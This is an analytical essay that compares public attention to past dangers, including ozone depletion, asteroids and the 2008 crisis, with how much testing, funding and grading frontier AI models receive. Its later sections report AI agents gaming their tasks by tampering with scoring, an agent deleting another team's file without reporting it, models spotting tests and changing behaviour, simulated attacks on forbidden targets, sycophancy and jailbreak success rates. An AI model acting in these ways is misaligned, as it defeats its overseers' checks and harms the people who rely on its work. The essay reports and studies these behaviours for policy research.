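In one theory, editors give a subject prominence, their audience concludes that it is important, and politicians respond to what voters think important. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the second of these steps during the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television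 news programmes. The correlation between the emphasis that major news items gave to each issue and the emphasis that voters gave it was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

This famous correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. McCombs and Shaw's tables list only five main issues, so it probably rests on about five pairs of numbers. Editors may also have been following their readers, or both may have been reacting to the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw accepted that the correlation did not prove that the press sets the agenda. They did find some evidence that voters notice more than the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about the party they preferred.

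Even if editors do influence which dangers voters worry about, that concern may not lead to prevention, because a politician can respond to it with a speech and do nothing more.

### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, a problem alarms some experts but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. Next, people realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away benefits that millions of them enjoy. In the fourth stage, some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, so interest declines and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up when attention was at its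 peak usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting to watch. The second condition fits AI very well. The first fits the harm AI has done so far, but not extinction.

The critical point for prevention is when people learn what it would cost. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) points out that Downs did not make clear whether governments act before or after this point. If they act before it, an agency already exists by the time the public loses interest, and agencies do not close by themselves. If they wait, the public's alarm may produce nothing that lasts.

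Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas they compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's point that a burst of attention has lasting effects. However, the areas differed widely. According to their figures, activity in housing was no higher in the decades after its 1940s peak than before it.

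They also accepted that reorganising a government sometimes changes only its organisation chart. Downs's own example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981.

### Windows of opportunity and disasters

The American political scientist John Kingdon thought that attention alone does not produce reform, because three conditions must coincide during a brief "window of opportunity". *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that policymakers must be paying attention to the problem, a workable solution must already exist, and the policymakers must have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Attention can shift in days, but a solution takes years to develop and to become acceptable to specialists, so its advocates have to prepare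 it in advance and wait.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists several reasons a policy window can close, including that the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or nobody can agree on a single alternative. In Kingdon's terms, Michie had a solution in 1973 when he suggested auditing computer programs, but he had neither the public's attention nor a politician who wanted to act.

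Multiple streams theory is popular partly because it is easy to apply. Cairney and Jones observe that a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but only 334 that really used it. The theory is also hard to refute, because after any reform somebody can identify a problem, a solution and a willing politician. It is more useful as advice to prepare a remedy early than for predicting whether a government will adopt the remedy.

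A sudden, visible harm, known as a focusing event, is one way to create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to measure it. Under his definition, the event must also be fairly rare, its actual or potential harm must be concentrated on a place or a group, and officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. The event exposes a policy failure, groups mobilise, and the government learns from the failure and changes its rules.

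Each of these steps can fail. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after a disaster, groups often try to limit attention to an issue as well as to widen it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that many disasters bring only a short rise in attention, and that a single event is usually not enough. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy. Many laws passed after such events just give more money to existing institutions, so a new law is not proof of learning. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers.

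The best example of a focusing event producing a lasting check may come from medicine. In 1972 the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), this scandal and an earlier one about researchers infecting children with hepatitis led to the National Research Act of 1974. The act led to review boards for research on people at federally funded institutions. These boards can refuse to let a study begin, a power that critics of the colliders lacked.

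Attention can also go to the wrong danger. AI Impacts lists the outbreak of mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified food, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

### Who writes the rules

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers of companies, which matter a great deal to workers and managers but rarely interest voters. Politicians mostly stayed away from the subject, and managers got the rules they wanted because they lobbied skilfully and legislators deferred to their expertise. Culpepper thought these advantages mattered more than campaign donations. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), he summarised his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

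If he is right, attention to a danger helps prevent it by making it harder for companies to write their own rules, but only to the extent that the attention covers details such as which tests a regulator requires.

Companies also learn to campaign publicly. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small firms. They succeeded partly because they were united. When large companies disagree, as the heads of AI companies did in September 2026, a government may be able to play them off against one another. But Culpepper's theory is about conflicts of interest, so it cannot explain why officials with nothing to gain sometimes ignore a warning.

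### Five dangers and their dates

The dates of peak attention below are approximate, because no single measure covers all five cases.

| Danger | Early warning | Peak of attention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Mid-1970s in the US, late 1980s worldwide | US ban on most aerosols containing CFCs, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Asteroid impact | 1980 | 1994–98 | NASA programme to find the largest near-Earth asteroids, 1998 |
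| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976–77 | Voluntary pause, 1974; US guidelines, 1976 |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1988, about 2007, and 2019 | Treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but emissions were still rising in 2024 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 1998 | September 2008 | US reform law in 2010, after the damage |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the US government banned most of those containing CFCs in 1978. Interest then declined as if the problem had been solved, although CFCs had many other uses. This decline fits both Downs's cycle and the idea that a window closes when a problem seems fixed.

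Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, so the dates do not support AI Impacts' listing of the convention as a result of that discovery. The discovery probably did help the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which AI Impacts also lists as a result, but diplomats had already spent years on the problem and had a framework ready. Kingdon's theory explains this better than a simple story in which a shock produced a treaty. The protocol at first required only large cuts in CFCs, and later amendments turned these into a phase-out.

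With recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, the order was almost reversed. Biologists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to discuss how to resume safely, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The greatest public alarm came afterwards, when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether to let Harvard do the work. So experts can begin checking a danger before the press draws attention to it.

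It is less clear what the pause prevented. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe, and no serious accident is known. Asilomar has such a good reputation that MIRI had Katja Grace write *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a 67-page case study. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the study was meant to check whether the basic story was true and find out what people might learn from it about AI.

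Asteroids became a serious concern in 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In July 1994 people watched on television as fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. This was an unusual focusing event, because it hurt nobody and astronomers had predicted it a year earlier. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal for smaller asteroids, with a deadline of 2020, but did not provide enough money. By 2020 astronomers had found fewer than half of these smaller asteroids.

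Climate change has had more attention than any of the other dangers, in several peaks. MIRI dates the first concern to the early 1970s, but a scientific panel had warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. Governments responded with treaties and eventually large subsidies for clean energy, but emissions kept growing for decades. Downs's account of costs fits this case well, because most people in rich countries benefited from cheap fossil fuels.

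In 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether her agency should regulate the derivatives that banks traded privately. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Rubin and Lawrence Summers at the Treasury opposed her. That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge debts and derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to arrange a private rescue. Born had feared this kind of crisis, but Congress still barred her agency from making new rules for six months, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation.

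Born's proposal might not have prevented the crisis of 2008, which started with bad mortgages, although derivatives helped to spread the losses. Still, the case shows that a warning can fail even when it reaches the right people. Hers came from a responsible agency and had a near miss to support it, but the people with more power did not believe it, and the public was not paying attention.

### Sinick's comparison of past cases

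In the 2013 study for MIRI, Sinick and Muehlhauser chose six features that would make a past case a good guide to how policymakers will handle AGI:

- The danger may become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience with it.
- Avoiding it may require difficult global coordination.
- Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to prevent it.
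- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

They judged that they could learn little from climate change, mainly because the expected damage was much smaller and would fall on poor people in poor countries rather than on policymakers. They excluded solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, because even the highest estimate of expected losses was $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the financial crisis alone cost Americans about $13 trillion. They found smallpox only somewhat similar, since it had been killing people for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it before the global campaign.

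That left the financial crisis as the most informative case. Sinick thought important people had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters, and that no agency was responsible for some risks. He worried that people who considered the danger of AI small might likewise leave it to somebody else. He based his account of the crisis on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder. Blinder lists the "abysmal performance" of the rating agencies among the causes. The agencies were supposed to check how safe investments were, but they were not independent, because the firms selling the investments paid them.

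Sinick looked at three other cases even more briefly. Experts disagreed too much about cyberwarfare for him to reach a view. He had summarised the first 100 pages of a book on CFCs, and MIRI thought policymakers might have acted surprisingly quickly. He counted the Cuban missile crisis as evidence against trusting elites, even if the chance of nuclear war had been only 1%, because leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid such a war. MIRI described these investigations as very shallow and drew no confident conclusions. It listed recombinant DNA and asteroids for later study.

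The study acknowledged its limits, but its fifth feature is questionable. It assumes that policymakers have strong personal reasons to prevent an AI disaster, one of Sinick's own grounds for optimism. They also have strong reasons to build AI, including economic growth and military advantage. Climate change resembles AI more in this respect than MIRI allowed, because in both cases the people who would have to restrain the dangerous activity also benefit greatly from it.

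### A search for early action

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for efforts to deal with a severe and complex problem decades before it arrived, without wide support from scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. He spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and found no clear example.

Korzekwa gave 19 of the cases a score out of 10 based on seven criteria. Two of these, how early the action came and how little feedback was available, made up about two-thirds of the weight. No case scored higher than that of the physicist Leó Szilárd, which scored 7.24 and was Korzekwa's standard of comparison. Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw its use in explosives, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Asilomar scored 5.7, partly because a dangerous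 experiment could have happened immediately. The scores are very rough, and more than half of the cases could have beaten Szilárd's if Korzekwa's highest estimates for them were correct.

Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria scored 7.11, the highest of the new cases. It deserves a lower score, because doctors had already reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci from patients in the early 1940s. Korzekwa thought the warning had come more than twenty years before the first documented cases of resistance.

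Korzekwa's search does not show that early action fails, because a well-supported effort with plenty of feedback would score badly even if it worked perfectly. The Montreal Protocol was also not among the leads. Korzekwa found that people nearly always had some feedback, even in cases where he had expected none. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss army learned from other countries' wars when it built its mountain defences. He offered two interpretations. Either feedback is common, so people working on AI will get some too, or AI is unusual because the first serious failure could be the last. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the first interpretation for lesser failures, but it does not show whether a system capable of taking over would give any warning.

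### What else prevention needed

The remedies for ozone depletion, asteroids and recombinant DNA all imposed little burden compared with the possible harm. For years NASA spent only about $4 million annually on its search for asteroids. Biologists could continue most of their experiments in safer laboratories, and industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals. In each case there was also a body responsible for acting: NASA, the NIH, or national environment agencies working with the United Nations. Few actors had to cooperate. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the NIH could withhold grants from scientists who ignored its guidelines. People could also measure progress by counting asteroids or monitoring ozone.

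Climate change is well measured, but almost none of the other conditions that help prevention are present. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, no agency has authority over them all, and replacing those fuels was expensive for a long time. Even favorable conditions don't guarantee prevention. Born led an agency and only a few officials needed convincing, but the financial crisis still happened.

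A remedy's low cost may also be a result of action rather than a condition for it. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when limits seemed likely again. An estimate made in 1982 of the cost of saving the ozone layer would have been much too high. Methods for checking AI could also become cheaper if they were required, because companies would have more reason to improve them.

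Five cases cannot show which of these conditions matter most, because there are nearly as many conditions as cases. The cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative. People remember Born's warning because a crisis followed, and have forgotten most of the other financial warnings from the 1990s. Successful prevention can also go unnoticed. When computers kept working on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the Y2K problem had never been serious, although programmers had spent years fixing it.

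The comparison should also include false alarms. Korzekwa included Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted mass famine in the 1970s and attracted a great deal of attention. Studying only real dangers makes heeding warnings seem wiser than it was at the time, when nobody could be sure which warnings were true. A fairer test would take every warning scientists published in one year, such as 1975, and find out what happened to each.

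## How much checking AI systems get and how good it is

The checking of AI systems has to be measured less directly than the search for large asteroids. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left, but nobody can do the same for the ways an AI system might cause serious harm. The main measures are the number of people who work on AI safety, the money they get, the tests each model goes through, and the grades outsiders give those tests.

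### People who work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) puts the total at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, 300 of them in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. Two other estimates from about that time also gave 300, but a reader noticed that both seemed to rely on the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence for that number.

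In 2025 McAleese repeated the exercise. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many of their staff worked on safety. He counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. Technical staff had doubled in three years, or grown about 26% a year. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is probably too large to be real, and may be partly due to a more thorough search.

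Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. The method misses many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who do safety work without calling it that. A member of one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical safety staff, but McAleese's figure was 10. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on advanced AI.

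The numbers for the companies are the least certain. McAleese's 2025 list gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough count and wrote, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

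*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of advanced AI by August 2024, and the company may have hired many safety staff between the two counts. But most of the gap between 15 and 200 probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. The companies could easily settle the matter, but when the Future of Life Institute asked them for the size of their technical safety teams for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Z.ai's team works on immediate problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards.

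### An estimate of Sinick's ratio

Any estimate of Sinick's checking ratio is partly a guess, because nobody counts all the skilled hours available to society. If 500 million people do work that needs a degree or similar training, McAleese's 1,100 people contribute about two of every million skilled hours.

The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Only about 100 of the 1,100 worked at the three organisations that McAleese classed as evaluators: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two groups that test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research. If only those 100 count as checkers and a billion people count as skilled, the ratio is one hour in ten million. If 3,000 people count as checkers, to allow for those McAleese missed, and only 300 million people are skilled, it is one hour in 100,000.

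The trend in the share of skilled workers who work on AI safety is much clearer than the level. Only four of the 70 technical groups on McAleese's list existed when Sinick wrote in 2013, and they probably had no more than a few dozen people working on safety. The world's skilled workforce has not grown anything like tenfold since then, so the share has probably risen at least tenfold, and Sinick was right about the direction.

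He also suggested that 10% of AI researchers, or fewer, might be enough. Olson's figure of 3.4% is lower, but it is a share of 11,000 employees who include salespeople, lawyers and managers. If only a third of them do research, about 10% of the researchers work on safety. However, as with the published papers, much of that safety research does not involve checking AI systems.

A ratio of human hours also leaves out risk-checking done by machines. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its strongest models reviews everything its internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. This monitoring takes very few human hours.

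### Money

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists the main charitable funders' 2024 contributions to AI safety as $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Longterm Wiki, citing the same overview, puts the year's total at $110–130 million. A reader's list came to $189 million, but it included a $30 million guess for one funder that looked much too high.

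By comparison, Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024. Charitable safety funding was about one dollar for every 2,000 that companies invested. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance because it leaves out most of what companies spend on their own safety teams. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $1 million a year, including computing, adding them to the charitable funding would bring the total to nearly $500 million, or about one dollar for every 500 invested. Corporate investment also includes company takeovers, which do not make any model more powerful.

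Governments and companies have since promised more money. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that the UK's institute had secured £100 million until 2030, the most of any in the network. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit part of OpenAI, promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as one of its main areas. A fifth of that would exceed all the charitable funding of 2024, but the foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, whose products need checking.

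### What happens to a frontier model

Frontier developers have adopted nearly all of their current checks since 2022. The table gives the earliest clear example of each, though some had cruder earlier versions. In 2019, for example, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

| Check | What it is | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A developer's public report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards | OpenAI's DALL·E 2, April 2022 |
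| Dangerous-capability test | An attempt to find out whether a model could, for example, help to make a weapon or copy itself | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–23 |
| Outside evaluation | The same kind of test by another organisation | METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 |
| Safety framework | A company's rules on which test results call for stronger safeguards or a halt | Anthropic, September 2023 |
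| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, October 2025 |

Safety frameworks spread fastest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had one by 2025. Tests for dangerous capabilities spread more slowly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

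The tests now cover much more than weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses models for five dangers: cyberattacks, manipulation of people or other models, strategic deception, AI research that escapes human control, and self-replication. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do and criminals might get around them.

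Outside testers get limited time with models and limited access to them. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute how long they had let any outsider test a model continuously before release, and both answered between two and three weeks. OpenAI supplied a helpful-only model, while Google DeepMind turned off only the safeguards relevant to each tester's subject. No company reported giving outsiders direct access to a model's internal workings. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release.

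OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its own staff were using the model widely. This timing would matter little if the danger were a model helping terrorists, but a model that might sabotage research or escape could do so inside the company, before any customer used it. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in its answers and said it was speeding up work on internal safeguards.

After release, companies watch for misuse, pay outsiders who report flaws, and sometimes withdraw a model, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update led GPT-4o to flatter its users. Public competitions also test models. In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan and AISI invited people to make 22 models misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%). In November 2026 its latest contest recorded 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%). The contests used different models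 and probably different tasks, so the lower rate is only weak evidence that safeguards have improved.

### What the graders found

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Up to 3 June, its researchers collected public documents and companies' survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

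| Company | Overall grade (score) | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
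| Mistral | F (0.33) | None | F | F |

Risk assessment is the area closest to checking, since it covers tests that companies carried out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for it. Their drop to C+ may reflect higher expectations for companies with more dangerous models rather than less testing, because the experts grade against an absolute standard and choose their own weights.

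The overall grades are a looser guide to the quality of checking because they also cover watermarks, user privacy and military work. One indicator is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute had organised. A developer could therefore run excellent tests and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics, but this is only one of 37 indicators and cannot explain an F.

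SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only how well companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Its 2025 scores ran from 18% for xAI to 35% for Anthropic. *Lab Safety Culture* reports that no company did better than "weak". SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both judge companies largely by what they publish, so a company that tests carefully but secretly will get a low grade from both. It may deserve that grade, because outsiders can't tell whether its tests are any good.

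More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 British summit. The experts graded methods rather than companies. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, they found that many safeguards were improving but risk management was still fallible. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

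### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Most public information about a model's safety comes from its developer. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to change that. The company writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, and publishes every result. At launch, the tracker included 17 tests and covered 78 models.

The test that drew the most notice measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is called reward hacking. As described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte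 file that another team was using and did not report doing so.

Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Models from one company can differ almost as much as models from different companies, so a company's general reputation for safety is a poor guide to any particular model.

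GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score, but a business that gave it 10,000 such tasks a day could still expect about 80 cases of cheating daily. OpenAI said in early December that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, so the true rate may be higher. Agents that behave well on office tasks may still misbehave in other settings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier model in the same family attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors did in simulated hacking exercises.

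A low success rate per attempt may not mean a low risk, because attackers can keep trying. According to Gray Swan's figures, attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons in 2.9% of single attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, though, and a company may ban a user long before the fiftieth.

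Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another independent index on the same day. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but does not yet cover what agents do when working alone.

### Competence, independence and power to stop

None of the present checks clearly has all three marks of an effective check.

| Who checks | Competence | Independence | Power to stop a release |
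|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own testers | High, with the fullest access | None | Only if executives agree |
| Outside testers invited by developers | High, but short of time and access | Mixed | None |
| AISI | High | Strong | Can warn and publish |
| Future of Life Institute | Expert panel, but relies on documents | Free of the companies, but campaigns on AI | None |
| SaferAI | Specialised, but relies on documents | Free of the companies | None |
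| International AI Safety Report | Very broad, but runs no tests | Strong | None |
| Gray Swan | High for short tasks and safeguards | Separate from developers, but sells AI security | None |
| US government | Hard to judge from outside | Free of the companies, but open to political pressure | Yes, and used it in 2026 |

Outside testers differ most in how independent they are. OpenAI named six to the Future of Life Institute, but described only three as having no financial ties to OpenAI: AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR. Google DeepMind pays its testers, but the payment doesn't depend on what they conclude. Both companies have the final say over what their own reports include about outside testers' findings. Testers also need OpenAI's approval to publish results from tests done before a model's release. METR has published under these terms and said that OpenAI's review did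 not change its conclusions, so the arrangement can work, but it depends on the company acting in good faith.

AI companies have weak internal checks for stopping a release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Four of the leading developers have also weakened their promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

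The US government has now shown that it can hold back a finished AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July. But the concern with Anthropic's models was their skill at hacking, and officials checking for that may not notice a model that deceives its developers.

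### Has testing kept pace?

More testing can still leave more danger unchecked. Suppose that a system has D serious ways to go wrong and that testers examine a share c of them. The number they miss is

U = D(1 − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the number of dangers (D) grows from 100 to 400 as the system learns to use tools and work alone, while the share testers examine (c) rises from 20% to 50%. Testers then examine 200 dangers instead of 20, but the number they miss rises from 80 to 200. To keep it at 80, they would have to examine 320 of the 400.

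This simple sum treats all dangers as equally bad. Good testers start with the worst, so the harm from the dangers they miss could shrink even as the number of missed dangers grows. But the harm could also grow faster than the number if the worst dangers are new ones that nobody has a test for.

A hard test of AI systems can become an easy one within months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberate way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation OpenAI released in July, failed all 12 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded in all 12. No safety team has grown at a speed comparable to that improvement. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which of them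 is more dangerous, and AISI had no harder one of this kind.

Cheating also makes the results harder to trust, because a model that finds the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test will seem more skilled than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. Outsiders also have less information to work with. Stanford HAI found that developers' transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

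There is a reasonable case that checking can keep up. AISI built the harder test and published its results within two weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release. Gray Swan can run the same tests on a new model as on dozens of others, and computers do most of that work, so a staff that grows by 26% a year could increase its checking by far more than 26%. More capable models are also not necessarily more dangerous. On Gray Swan's test, the strongest model cheated least. If developers can train models to behave better as they become more capable, the need for checking may grow slowly.

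That case is fairly convincing for dangers that show up in a short test, such as a model's willingness to explain how to make a poison. It is much less convincing for an agent that works for weeks, because a tester with two weeks of access cannot observe a month of behaviour, or for an agent that can detect when it is being watched. It is weakest for models that only the developer's staff can use, since Gray Swan and the other public graders cannot test them.

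## Whether better checks have followed attention to AI danger

Most current checks on frontier models were introduced in the same few years that AI danger became headline news. Sinick would have expected attention and checking to rise together, but three different causes could explain why they did.

Attention may cause checking, because voters, journalists and employees who hear of a danger push companies and governments to investigate it. Growing capability may cause both attention and checking, since a model that can break into computer networks alarms the public and also gives its developer reason to test it. Incidents may also cause both, since an accident gets into the news and shows engineers what to fix. When checks are likely to appear, and who is likely to adopt them, depends on which explanation is right.

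| | If attention is the cause | If capability is the cause | If incidents are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When checks appear | After peaks of attention, even if models have not changed, and they fade as interest fades | When models gain a dangerous ability, sometimes before the public hears of it | Within weeks of a failure, and aimed at that kind of failure |
| Which developers check most | Those most in the public eye | Those with the strongest models | Those that had an incident |
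| Which countries act most | Those with the most worried public | Those whose companies build the strongest models | Those where the harm happened |

The causes can also work in sequence, with capability making incidents possible, incidents attracting attention, and attention putting pressure on companies. For Sinick's argument, it matters whether the checks would have been weaker if the same models had failed in the same ways while few people were paying attention.

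### 2014 to 2016: attention with little to check

The wave of attention to AI danger in 2014 and 2015 comes closest to testing whether attention alone leads to better checks, because no AI system had done serious harm by then. The most impressive systems recognised photographs or played old video games. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the Future of Life Institute published its first open letter in January 2015.

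Within two years the attention had led to new funding and organisations. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and it committed about $7 million to a first round of 37 research projects. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they worried about what AI might do. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, and two months later Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley for research on keeping AI beneficial.

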